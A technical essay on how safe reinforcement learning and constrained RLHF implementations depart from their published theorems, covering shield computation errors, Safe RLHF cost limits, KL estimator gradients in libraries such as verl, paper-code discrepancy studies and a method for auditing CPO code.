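Approximating the physics adds a smaller error. Markgraf and colleagues discretize the equations of motion with the explicit Euler method, which treats the speed as constant during each step. At an acceleration of 8 rad/s², the predicted angle is off by 0.01 rad after one 0.05 s step. The filter's predictions would exactly match a simulator that takes the same Euler steps, but not a real pendulum.

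Guerrier and colleagues mention that barrier functions for sampled systems exist. Another option is to compute every state the robot could pass through between filter runs and require all of them to be safe. An auditor should also check whether the environment repeats each action. If it applies each action for four simulator steps and the filter runs only once, the interval between filter runs is four times the simulator's time step.

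### Errors in the tool that computes a shield

Before training, a model checker uses a finite model of the task to calculate the probabilities a shield depends on, such as the highest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state after each action. The usual algorithm, value iteration, starts with a probability of zero for every safe state and repeatedly updates each state from its successors. Many tools stop when the largest change in a round is below a threshold such as 10⁻⁶.

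An estimate can change very little in one round and still be far from the true value. Suppose that at each step an agent enters an unsafe state with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷, reaches its goal with the same probability and otherwise stays where it is. The true probability of eventually entering the unsafe state is 0.5. The first round changes the estimate from 0 to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the threshold, so the tool stops and reports almost no risk. A shield that blocks actions with a risk above 1% would then allow an action whose true risk is 50%.

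When value iteration uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the remaining error is at most 99 times the largest change in any state's value during the last iteration. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is computed without a discount, so the last change gives no such limit on its error.

Haddad and Monmege showed in 2014 that this stopping rule can produce very inaccurate results. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017), Baier, Klein and colleagues tried it on a model with 41 states and a true probability of 0.5. The model checker PRISM returned about 0.1943, and another tool, MRMC, returned 0. They also found an error in a model not designed to expose the problem, a simplified error handler for which value iteration gave 0.33 and a sound method gave 0.69.

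Such large errors appear to be rare. On 294 standard benchmark problems, Baier and colleagues found that 67 results missed the requested precision of 10⁻⁶, but only two were off by more than 10⁻³ and none by more than 10⁻². *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) also reports that ordinary value iteration meets the requested precision in most case studies. An error of 10⁻³ matters little to a shield with a 1% threshold unless an action's risk is very close to 1%. But a user cannot tell from the output whether the result for a new model is one of the inaccurate ones.

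Value iteration starts from zero and approaches the true probability from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. This makes actions look safer than they are if the tool computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state. If it computes the probability of reaching a safe goal instead, actions look less safe than they are, which is harmless for a shield.

Interval iteration fixes the stopping rule by computing lower and upper bounds on the risk and stopping only when they are close. A shield should then compare the upper bound with its threshold. Interval iteration first has to simplify parts of the model where the agent could loop forever, because otherwise the upper bound may stay too high.

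Even the corrected methods have had bugs. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the published pseudocode of another sound method omitted a detail that affects only one of 78 benchmark models. They also found that interval iteration for expected rewards in the model checker mcsta never converges for some inputs.

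Rounding also causes errors. Double-precision arithmetic stores 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ as exactly 1, so a test for certain safety could pass when a tiny risk remains. Kohlen and colleagues round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the true value stays between them. Their implementation is backed by a machine-checked proof and ran about as fast as existing tools. In *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (2026), Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues compare floating-point and exact arithmetic on three sets of benchmarks and recommend value iteration, including its optimistic variant, as a sensible default. For a shield, the optimistic variant is better because it checks its guess for an upper bound before it stops.

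## Constraints in the training of language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The language model is the policy, each action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one answer to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Two constraints are common. One limits how harmful the answers are, and the other keeps the trained model close to a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

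### A limit on average harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied constrained reinforcement learning to RLHF in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers by harmfulness and labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or self-harm. The researchers trained a cost model on these judgments to give each answer a score C, positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. They then used a Lagrangian method to train the language model on both the reward score and the cost score.

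The stated goal is C ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer the model could give. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

E[C] + d ≤ 0

The average cost must therefore be at most −d, a limit set to 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two. According to human labelers, the share of harmful answers to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% after the third round.

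The limit on the mean does not guarantee this large improvement. Dai and colleagues introduce d to control the probability of a harmful answer. A limit on the mean would bound the probability of a high cost if costs were never negative, but these costs can be negative. In the cost model's training, 1/(1 + e^(−C)) is the predicted probability that an answer with score C is harmful, so a score of −3 corresponds to about 5%. If half of the answers score −10 and the other half score 4, the mean is also −3, but the average predicted probability of harm is 49%.

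The effect of the limit also depends on the mix of prompts. If 80% of prompts are unrelated to safety and their answers score −10, the answers to the other 20% can average 25 without pushing the overall mean above −3. Between rounds, the researchers changed the mix and trained a new cost model, so a limit of −3 meant something different in the second round than in the third. In those two rounds, the cost model also gave about 15% of its test answers a score with the wrong sign.

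### From the formulas to a program

The multiplier responds to a moving average of the cost model's scores, as in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a multimodal version of the method. Dai and colleagues do not give the length of the averaging window, so an auditor has to find it in the code to know how many past policies the average covers.

The auditor should also check whether the code normalizes the scores. If it divides them by a standard deviation of 5, zero still separates safe from harmful answers, but a limit of −3 on the new scale equals −15 on the original scale. If it subtracts a mean of −5, the boundary moves from 0 to 5, and a safe answer that scored −3 now scores 2.

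Even the sign of d can cause an error. The original constraint is E[C] + d ≤ 0, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) restates it as E[C] ≤ d. A programmer who copies d = 3 from the original into the restated version sets the limit at 3 instead of −3, which permits an average answer that the cost model scores as harmful.

The original formula for the policy update has a more subtle problem. PPO, the underlying algorithm, clips its loss so that changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction, here 10%, brings no further gain. Dai and colleagues write separate clipped losses for reward and cost, then subtract λ times the cost loss, which makes the clipping of the cost act on the wrong side. If a token raises the expected cost, the formula keeps lowering its probability even after it has fallen by more than 10%, but stops lowering it if it has risen by more than 10%. A program can avoid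 this by combining the reward and cost advantages before clipping, which departs from the printed formula but is closer to how PPO is meant to work.

The constraint also applies only to answers sampled the way they are in training. Dai and colleagues trained with a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, but compared the finished models' reward and cost scores using greedy search, which picks the most likely token at each step. A low cost under greedy search is weak evidence about the cost of sampled answers.

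### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the main weakness of a mean limit "safety compensation". In their example, a model gives two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The mean is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0, although the second answer is harmful.

The paper also tested this in training, starting with a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the limit on average cost did not make the model safer, while training with the paper's method reduced the number of unsafe answers.

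The method replaces C with max(C, 0) before averaging. In the example, the costs become 0 and 5 and the mean becomes 2.5, so the very safe answer no longer offsets the harmful one. Because the new cost is never negative, its mean can be zero only if every answer is safe, which restores the original goal. The algorithm trains on reward alone for answers with C ≤ 0, and on both reward and cost for the others.

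The equivalence requires λ to have no upper bound. The mean of max(C, 0) is never below zero, so updates never lower λ, and they keep raising it as long as any harmful answers remain. At any finite λ, the method is a penalty that a high enough reward can outweigh. The method also depends on the cost model as much as *Safe RLHF* does, because a harmful answer that the cost model scores at −1 adds nothing to the penalty.

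Other researchers have changed the constraint in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and proposes a probabilistic guarantee. If the constraint is still on the mean, this protects against sampling error but does not prevent safety compensation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, an approach that constrains the distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

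### Estimating the distance from a reference model

To keep a model close to its reference, most programs maximize

E[reward] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

Here y is an answer sampled from the trained model π, and π_ref is the reference model. With a fixed β, this penalizes the KL divergence but sets no upper limit on it. verl, an open-source training library from ByteDance, also has an adaptive option that raises β when the measured divergence is above a target and lowers β when the divergence is below it. This option caps the error at 20% of the target, so β rises no faster when the divergence is ten times the target than when it is 20% above the target.

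A program can't add up the divergence over all possible answers, so it estimates it from samples. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each with probability 0.5, and the trained model gives A with probability 0.8. The true divergence is 0.193, and its gradient with respect to the probability of A is log 4 ≈ 1.39. A positive gradient means training should make A less likely. The table shows the three common estimators, k1, k2 and k3.

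| Estimator | Formula | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Gradient as a loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log(π/π_ref) | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.193 | 0 | 1.39 |
| k2 | ½ (log(π/π_ref))² | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.172 | 1.39 | −0.31 |
| k3 | log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.193 | 1.88 | −0.49 |

The estimators k1 and k3 both give the correct KL divergence on average, and k3 usually varies less between samples. The full gradient of that average is the sum of two parts, one from changes in how often the model gives each answer and one from changes in the estimator's value for that answer. If a program uses the estimate as a loss, automatic differentiation includes only the second part, while if it subtracts the estimate from the reward, the gradient includes only the first.

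When used as a loss, k1 therefore has an average gradient of zero and adds only noise, while k2 has the right gradient even though its average value is wrong. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, prove these results in general and show that k3, used as a loss, follows the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction.

k3 is worse when used in the reward. It penalizes B more than A, even though the trained model already produces B too rarely, so it pushes the model further from the reference. In this example, k3 has this effect at every probability of A except 0.5.

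Both directions of the divergence are zero when the two models are identical, but they lead to different policies once there is a reward. Suppose answer A earns a reward of 1, answer B earns 0 and β is 0.1. The best policy for the intended objective gives B about once in 22,000 answers, while the best policy with k3 as a loss gives it about once in 21. The k3 loss therefore produces about a thousand times as many harmful answers if B is harmful, but it is the safer choice if the reward model is wrong and B is the better answer.

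Inconsistent terminology makes this harder to audit. Tang and Munos call KL(π_ref‖π) the reverse divergence, while *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses "reverse" for KL(π‖π_ref). A specification should therefore give the formula.

### What the wrong gradients do in practice

Tang and Munos found these errors in the code or pseudocode of several widely used projects, including the TRL library and GRPO, an algorithm for training models to reason. They call the k3 loss a bug, though other researchers treat it as a design choice. The k3 loss is a silent gap if the stated objective contains KL(π‖π_ref).

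The first test of the estimators used a problem with 100 possible outcomes, where the exact gradient could be computed. The divergence grew when k1 was used as a loss and shrank with k3, but more slowly than with a correct gradient. With a reward added, training with k3 converged to the best policy for the opposite divergence.

The effect on language models depended on how far the model was from its reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, the k3 loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at each level of divergence. They suspect that the model stayed so close to its reference that the two gradient directions hardly differed. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, so the two started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the k3 loss made little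 progress.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, the only one of their four configurations with the right gradient. It collapsed with k3 in the reward, as one would expect from the two-answer example. Training was stable with k3 as a loss, despite the wrong gradient.

With k1 as a loss, the Qwen model became unstable at β = 0.1 and 1, but not at 0.05 or 0.3. The Llama model became unstable at 0.05, 0.3 and 1, but not at 0.1. The lack of a consistent trend fits the theory that this loss only adds noise. Correct gradients also led to better results on mathematics and on college-level science questions outside the training task. These comparisons used answers generated by the current model. When an older version generates the answers, none of the four configurations has the right gradient.

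A loss computed separately for each token also fails to account for how early tokens affect which later tokens the model can produce. Suppose the trained model and the reference give an answer's first token the same probability but differ widely in the probabilities they give the rest. The token-level loss does not discourage that first token, even though it leads to a large divergence. The full gradient multiplies each token's gradient by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer. In the imitation experiment by Tang and Munos, the full gradient reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level loss.

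verl's code includes all three estimators and a comment warning that k1 and k3 have the wrong expected gradient. Adding a plus sign to the name, as in "k3+", keeps the estimator's value but takes the gradient from k2. This fixes the token-level gradient when the estimate is used as a loss, but has no effect when the estimate is part of the reward, because only its value is used there.

The plain k3 option in verl also caps each token's estimate at 10. A token exceeds the cap, and contributes no gradient, when the reference gives it more than about 13.6 times the probability that the trained model does. In the two-answer example, if the trained model gives B with probability 0.03, the average gradient of the k3 loss is 0.48 with the cap and 16.2 without it. The correct value is 3.48. The cap prevents extreme updates, but it also removes most of the pull toward the reference when the model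 has moved far away. The gradient of "k3+" is not capped.

### Averaging by token or by answer

A batch usually contains answers of different lengths, and verl offers four ways to combine their token losses. For example, a batch might contain one answer of 10 tokens and one of 1,000, each with a total log-ratio of 10. The log-ratio per token is then 1 in the short answer and 0.01 in the long one. The table shows each token's weight and the resulting k1 estimate of the divergence under each setting. For the setting whose name ends in "norm", the fixed divisor is 1,000.

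| Setting in verl | Weight per token, short answer | Weight per token, long answer | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| token-mean | 1/1,010 | 1/1,010 | 0.02 |
| seq-mean-token-sum | 1/2 | 1/2 | 10 |
| seq-mean-token-sum-norm | 1/2,000 | 1/2,000 | 0.01 |
| seq-mean-token-mean | 1/20 | 1/2,000 | 0.505 |

Only seq-mean-token-sum estimates the divergence between whole answers, the quantity in the stated objective. With token-mean, a program would appear to meet a target of 0.1 when the divergence per answer is 100 times the target. If a program averages the reward loss over tokens and sums the KL loss over each answer, β is in effect 505 times its stated value for this batch.

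The choice of how to average the loss also affects a limit on harm. The gradient of the average cost per answer gives every token the same weight, whatever the length of its answer. With seq-mean-token-mean, a token in a 10-token harmful answer gets 100 times the correction of a token in a 1,000-token answer with the same advantage, so long harmful answers get too little correction. The usual default, token-mean, weights all tokens in a batch equally, but its overall scale shrinks as the answers get longer.

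The averaging setting can also change meaning when a program splits a batch into smaller pieces to save memory. The policy losses in verl pass information about the whole batch to the averaging function. If a new loss omits the total token count, the function divides by the number of tokens in the current piece. With one answer per piece, token-mean then gives the same relative weights as seq-mean-token-mean. The function raises an error for the missing count only if the caller specified more than one parallel worker. The geo_mean loss in verl accepts the averaging setting but ignores it, as its documentation notes.

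Normalizing scores can remove a harm limit. GDPO, an option in verl for training on several scores at once, normalizes each score across a group of answers to the same prompt by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If a user adds harm as one of the scores, a safe answer with a cost of −10 and a harmful one with a cost of 5 become −0.71 and 0.71. So do two safe answers with costs of −9.1 and −8.9, and two harmful answers with costs of 5 and 6. After this step, the training signal can no longer be used to tell which answers were on the harmful side of zero.

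## How often implementations depart from their papers

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often safe reinforcement learning libraries depart from the papers they implement. The nearest measurements cover machine learning papers in general and libraries for ordinary reinforcement learning (which has no cost limit), and they suggest that departures are common.

### Discrepancies between papers and code

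*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 confirmed discrepancies between 72 papers, mostly in artificial intelligence, and their code. A discrepancy counts only if the code does something meaningfully different from the published method. The code can contradict the paper, leave out a step the paper describes, or include an important step the paper does not mention. In one case, the paper describes two small networks that compute a scale and a shift for a layer, but the code also restricts both values to between 0 and 1.

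The definition excludes bugs, routine engineering details and default settings that differ from the paper's if the user can change them, so some problems in safe reinforcement learning code would not count. FSRL's infinite default cost limit is a setting the user can change, and a strict reader might exclude the sign error in OmniSafe's CPO as a bug. The absence of the inflated cost from OmniSafe's CPO would count as a code omission.

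The cases come from complaints that users posted on the code-hosting site GitHub and from reports by researchers who tried to reproduce a paper.

| Source | Material searched | Candidates picked out by a language model | Left after manual check | Left after final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 10,636 issues in 1,890 repositories | 232 | 59 | 42 |
| Reproduction reports | 171 reports | 132 | 65 | 50 |

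These figures do not measure how often implementations depart from their papers, because a discrepancy on GitHub enters the dataset only if a user noticed and reported it and the small model that sorted the issues recognized it. The final check also removed cases that the available evidence could not confirm. The search found about 2 discrepancies per 100 repositories but 29 per 100 reproduction reports. Much of this difference is probably because people who reproduce a paper usually study its code closely.

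Closer reading finds many more discrepancies than were previously known. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the discrepancies that three models flagged in 20 papers on language and vision. Together with the known cases, this gave 129 distinct discrepancies, or more than six per paper. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran several detection systems on 20 papers from ICML 2025 and ICLR 2026 and confirmed 55 discrepancies, or 2.75 per paper. The second rate is the closest to an ordinary one, because it does not depend on earlier complaints about the papers. Both rates are minimums for the papers examined, since they exclude discrepancies that every system missed. Each covers only 20 papers, so they are weak evidence about other fields.

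### Automatic detection

A reliable automatic detector could supply the missing count of discrepancies between papers and code in safe reinforcement learning. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 language models a paper and its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). Paper omissions, where the paper leaves out a detail that is in the code, were the hardest to find. A model can detect a code omission by searching the code for something the paper describes, but to detect a paper omission it must identify which of many unmentioned details matter.

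Even 46.7% may be slightly too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 helped with the final check of the dataset, so a case that neither could recognize, even when given a description of it, would probably have been excluded.

Liu and colleagues built a system that uses several language model agents to compare a paper with its code in both directions. One agent lists claims from the paper, and another looks for the code that implements each claim and labels it as matched, partly matched, contradicted or not found. A third agent checks whether the second has attributed anything to the paper that isn't in it. If so, the third agent clarifies the claim and the comparison runs again, for up to two rounds. The system then starts from the code, picks out notable steps, discards those that matter little to the paper's contribution and looks for the rest in the text.

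The table shows results on the 92 real cases. Precision is the share of reported discrepancies that are real, leaving out real ones that the dataset does not list.

| System | Model | Cases found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | GPT-5.4 | 54 | 91.5% |
| Several agents, no clarification or filtering | GPT-5.4 | 69 | 74.2% |
| Dude | GPT-5.4 | 74 | 93.7% |
| One agent | GPT-5.5 | 59 | 93.7% |
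| Dude | GPT-5.5 | 76 | 96.2% |

Searching in both directions accounts for most of the gain in cases found, while the clarification and filtering steps restore the precision. Newer models also help, so the 46.7% figure is already out of date as a measure of what a single model can do. (The two studies used different models to judge whether a reported discrepancy matched a known one, so their figures are not strictly comparable.)

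Dude still missed some cases, including code that forces two numbers into the range from 0 to 1, apparently the example above. The code doesn't openly contradict the paper, so the reader has to work out what range of values it can produce. Finding the unit mismatch in CPO, where the code compares an episode total with a per-step average, requires the same kind of reasoning. A detector could therefore do well on this dataset and still miss some of the most serious gaps in a safety library. Nobody seems to have measured Dude's recall on such libraries.

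### Different programs for the same algorithm

Comparing implementations with each other can also reveal departures. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five implementations of PPO, the algorithm underneath PPO-Lagrangian, training each one five times on 56 Atari games with the same settings. Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL did better than a professional human tester in half of their runs, compared with fewer than 15% for RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced their library's poor results to a misleading code example in its repository, so users who followed the example would have had the same problem.

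The three better implementations differed significantly from one another in nine games. With 56 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about three games would differ by chance. The differences remained significant in only four of the nine games (Atlantis, ChopperCommand, DoubleDunk and Krull) after correction for the number of tests.

One cause of the score differences between implementations was the maximum episode length. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL ended episodes at 108,000 frames, but Baselines allowed longer ones. When Hundal and colleagues gave Baselines the same cap, its average score on Atlantis fell from 2.09 million to 0.85 million, close to the other two. With the cap, three games no longer showed a significant difference, and only ChopperCommand still differs by the corrected threshold. In a task with a cost limit, a longer episode would accumulate more cost, so the same oversight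 would change how strict the limit is.

The choice of implementation can also change a study's conclusions. Hundal and colleagues used a different implementation to repeat three experiments on the best settings for the DDPG algorithm, and two of the three original recommendations no longer held. They also identified 23 papers that treated different implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable.

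Comparing programs cannot show which one is right. Baselines contains the original PPO code, yet its episode cap was the only one that differed. If all the programs depart from the paper in the same way, the comparison does not reveal it. SafePO's quality checks have the same weakness. According to *Safety Gymnasium*, SafePO's developers compared their code line by line with established open-source programs where these existed, and then compared the results. That can catch copying mistakes but not errors already in the established programs.

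In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) listed nine changes in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely mentions or omits, such as rescaling rewards and clipping observations. They trained PPO and its predecessor TRPO with and without such changes. Each average reward in the table comes from at least 80 agents.

| Task | PPO with additions | PPO without | TRPO with additions | TRPO without |
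|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 2,791 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,043 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 674 | 1,030 | 586 |

On every task, the largest effect of the additions was greater than the largest effect of switching algorithms. PPO's best-known feature, a clipped objective that is meant to keep each new policy close to the old one, mattered less than people had assumed. PPO without the clipping earned similar rewards when it kept the additions.

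The clipping also failed to enforce its own limit on how much an action's probability may change. The new and old policies are identical at the start of an update, so the clipping has no effect on the first step. The size of that step depends on the optimizer, and the step can already exceed the limit. Engstrom and colleagues discovered this by measuring the probabilities. Final rewards do not show whether an algorithm stays within its trust region, as they point out, or whether most other safety guarantees hold.

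More recent work still reports such problems. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) finds that implementations of robust reinforcement learning, where agents must withstand disturbances, omit parts of the published pseudocode or train on different objectives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail.

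### Four safe reinforcement learning libraries

The next table compares four libraries with the statements in the relevant papers. It includes OmniSafe, SafePO and safety-starter-agents because researchers still use them as baselines. *RECREG* (2026) takes its versions of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian from OmniSafe, and *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses OmniSafe for its experiments and baselines. *SB-TRPO* (2025) builds on SafePO. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) follows safety-starter-agents for its PPO-Lagrangian baseline. The table also includes FSRL because it has a different design, which collects whole episodes.

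"Changed meaning" means that the code departs from the theorem or published rule without clear disclosure, and that the departure affects what a user can conclude. "Disclosed approximation" means that the paper or documentation describes the departure. "Faithful" applies only to the choice in that row, and "not checked" marks code outside this comparison.

| Choice | OmniSafe | FSRL | SafePO | safety-starter-agents |
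|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted or episode cost in the limit | Changed meaning | Changed meaning | Changed meaning | Disclosed approximation |
| Discount weight on later states | Changed meaning | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Future cost at a time limit | Faithful | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Costs of unfinished episodes | Changed meaning | Faithful | Not checked | Not checked |
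| Past policies in the average cost | Changed meaning | Faithful | Not checked | Not checked |
| Safety margin in CPO | Changed meaning | Not checked | Not checked | Disclosed approximation |
| Units of CPO's cost constraint | Changed meaning | Changed meaning | Not checked | Not checked |
| Sign in CPO's price on cost | Changed meaning (2023 source) | Faithful | Not checked | Not checked |
| Policy kept after a failed line search | Faithful | Changed meaning | Not checked | Not checked |
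| Update rule for λ | Faithful with SGD, changed meaning with Adam | Disclosed approximation | Disclosed approximation | Not checked |

Of the 21 entries with a verdict, 11 are changed meanings and one more depends on a setting. These counts do not estimate how often safe reinforcement learning code goes wrong. Most rows are included because at least one library has a problem with that choice, and the four libraries did not receive equal attention. OmniSafe has the most changed meanings partly because its documentation includes the source code, which makes it easy to inspect. The entries for SafePO come from its documentation, and the two disclosed approximations for safety-starter-agents come from the paper by Ray and colleagues.

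The verdicts also depend on the reference, and the whole first row would be faithful if the code were compared with the benchmark's definition of the limit instead of CPO's theorem. With a limit of 0, which SB-TRPO uses for its baselines, the same policies comply under either cost measure, because when costs are never negative, the discounted cost and the episode cost are each zero only if every step has zero cost.

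The last entry for safety-starter-agents could probably change after a check of the source code. According to Mestres and colleagues, the library computes the multiplier as λ = ln(1 + e^ϑ) and uses Adam to adjust ϑ instead of λ. This keeps λ positive but makes it slow to rise from near zero. With their learning rate of 0.05 and full-sized steps, raising λ from 0.01 to 1 takes about 103 updates, compared with 20 if Adam adjusted λ directly. This adds to the delay that Adam's averaging causes after a long period of low costs.

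### Do the theorems matter in practice?

A skeptic could reply that theorems in this field only motivate algorithms and that nobody relies on them. Researchers choose a method because its idea makes sense, then tune it and judge it by its results. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, for example, contains no theoretical results.

The paper by Mestres and colleagues is a good test of this view, because it proves a safety guarantee, uses the method on real robots and lists where the experiments depart from the theory. The method, RSGF-RL, first calculates an ordinary PPO step. It then changes the step as little as possible to satisfy

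αV + bᵀξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

where V is the estimated cost minus its limit, b is the gradient of the cost and ξ is the direction in which the policy's weights move. The positive settings α and β control how cautious the step is. If the first policy is safe, the theorem guarantees that, with high probability, V stays below a small bound throughout training. The bound depends on the bias and sampling error of the estimates.

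| In the theory | In the experiments |
|---|---|
| The constraint can limit the probability of any violation in an episode | A discounted sum of smoothed costs, because the original constraint tended to stall learning |
| Each update uses enough independent episodes | 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps each in the squatting task, fewer episodes than the theorem requires |
| The bias of the estimates has a known limit | Learned critics, repeated Adam steps and no discount weight on later states, with no tight limit on the resulting bias |
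| The gradient estimates are bounded | A normal distribution over actions, which has no bounds |
| The constraint stays the same | A height limit that tightens from 0.3 m to 0.2 m while the robot learns to crawl |

Mestres and colleagues say that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, and their settings for the squatting task show how loose. There, α is 0.00002 and β is 1, so even with unbiased estimates the bound on V is at least ε + 25,000ε², where ε is the allowed sampling error. To keep this bound below 1, or roughly one discounted unsafe step per episode, ε must be at most 0.0063. For a 99% guarantee over the run's roughly 6,000 updates, the theorem then requires at least 740,000 independent episodes per update, even if no cost estimate exceeds 1.

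The discount causes a separate problem. Their theory converts the discounted constraint into a minimum probability that an episode has no violations. With T steps per episode and a target violation probability of δ, that minimum is

1 − δ(1 − γᵀ) / (T(1 − γ)γᵀ⁻¹)

For the squatting task, where δ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and T = 500, this comes to −1.99. A probability can't be negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. At γ = 0.999, it would guarantee 87%, close to the target of 90%.

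The robots still behaved well. In the squatting simulation, RSGF-RL was safer and performed better than CPO, and it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian with very similar performance. PPO with a fixed penalty on unsafe behavior did about as well, but only when the penalty had the right weight for the task. A real drone running an RSGF-RL policy avoided moving obstacles. The evidence that the method is safe therefore comes from these experiments, and the theorem was mainly useful for designing the update.

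OmniSafe's tutorial on Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) presents the algorithm's theorems as "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". A user who reads this has no reason to suspect that OmniSafe's CPO class omits the safety margin and mixes two units of cost.

Several gaps also matter to readers who rely only on experimental results. When OmniSafe leaves out unfinished episodes or averages over past policies, the cost it logs can be wrong.

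These departures also matter when an algorithm is used as a baseline. When a paper reports that its method beats CPO, readers take this as evidence about the published algorithm. If the code almost never solves CPO's constrained problem, the comparison is with a different algorithm. Hundal and colleagues showed that changing the implementation can reverse a study's findings, and nothing suggests that safe reinforcement learning is an exception.

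Mestres and colleagues also show that a paper can disclose a gap between its theory and its code in little space. Like OmniSafe, their program leaves out the discount weight on later states, but they identify this as a source of bias in a short discussion of the differences between theory and practice.

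## Checking code against a written specification

An audit of a safe reinforcement learning library can start without training an agent. The auditor writes down the guarantee, finds the code for each part of it and runs single updates whose correct results are easy to work out. Language models can suggest where to look, but they still miss some discrepancies that take several steps of reasoning to find.

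### The specification sheet

The guarantee should fit on one page. The auditor should fill in the theorem's column from the paper before opening the code, because otherwise they may easily mistake what the code does for the specification. The sheet below is for CPO, with OmniSafe's 2023 source code as the implementation.

| Question | CPO's theorem | OmniSafe's CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Which cost? | The cost in the constraint | The environment's cost, without the paper's safety margin |
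| Over what horizon? | A discounted sum with no end | A plain sum over one episode for the measured cost, discounted sums for the predicted change |
| Averaged over what? | All episodes the policy could produce | The last 50 finished episodes in each process |
| For which policy? | Each new policy | Often a mixture of the current policy and earlier ones |
| With what probability? | Certain for the mean, nothing for single episodes | No confidence level |
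| How far over the limit? | At most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)² | No bound, because the code never computes ε |
| Under which assumptions? | Exact expectations and an exact solution to each update | Sampled data, learned critics, linear and quadratic approximations |
| What if a step fails? | Not covered | The old policy stays after 20 failed trials |

A user can answer some questions from the sheet before any testing. One who needs 99% of episodes to stay under the limit can stop at the fifth row, because neither the theorem nor the code guarantees that. One who cares only about the benchmark's episode cost can change the horizon in the middle column to a plain sum over 1,000 steps. The two columns then match more closely, but CPO's theorem no longer applies to the middle one, so the user needs a different theorem or must rely on experiments.

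### Symbols, variables and units

Next, the auditor finds the variable for each symbol in the update and writes down its unit. Cost per step and cost per episode are different units, even though the program stores both as plain numbers.

| Symbol | In OmniSafe's CPO | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| c | Logged episode cost minus `cost_limit` | Cost per episode |
| b | Gradient of the average cost advantage | Cost per step, per unit of weight change |
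| s = bᵀH⁻¹b | Computed from b | (Cost per step)² |
| δ | Permitted KL divergence | None |

The code then computes B = 2δ − c²/s. δ has no unit, so c²/s shouldn't either, but here its unit is (steps per episode)². With 1,000-step episodes, this makes c²/s a million times too large.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is easy to overlook in this exercise because it looks like a pure number, but its unit is steps.

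### Scaling tests

If every cost and the limit become ten times larger, the task is still the same, so CPO should take the same step. In the formulas, c and b grow by a factor of 10 and s by a factor of 100, while the price on cost ν shrinks by a factor of 10. Both c²/s and νb therefore stay the same. The test starts twice from the same policy:

```
x1 = update(reward_adv, cost_adv, ep_cost, limit)
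x2 = update(reward_adv, 10*cost_adv, 10*ep_cost, 10*limit)
check that x1 and x2 agree
```

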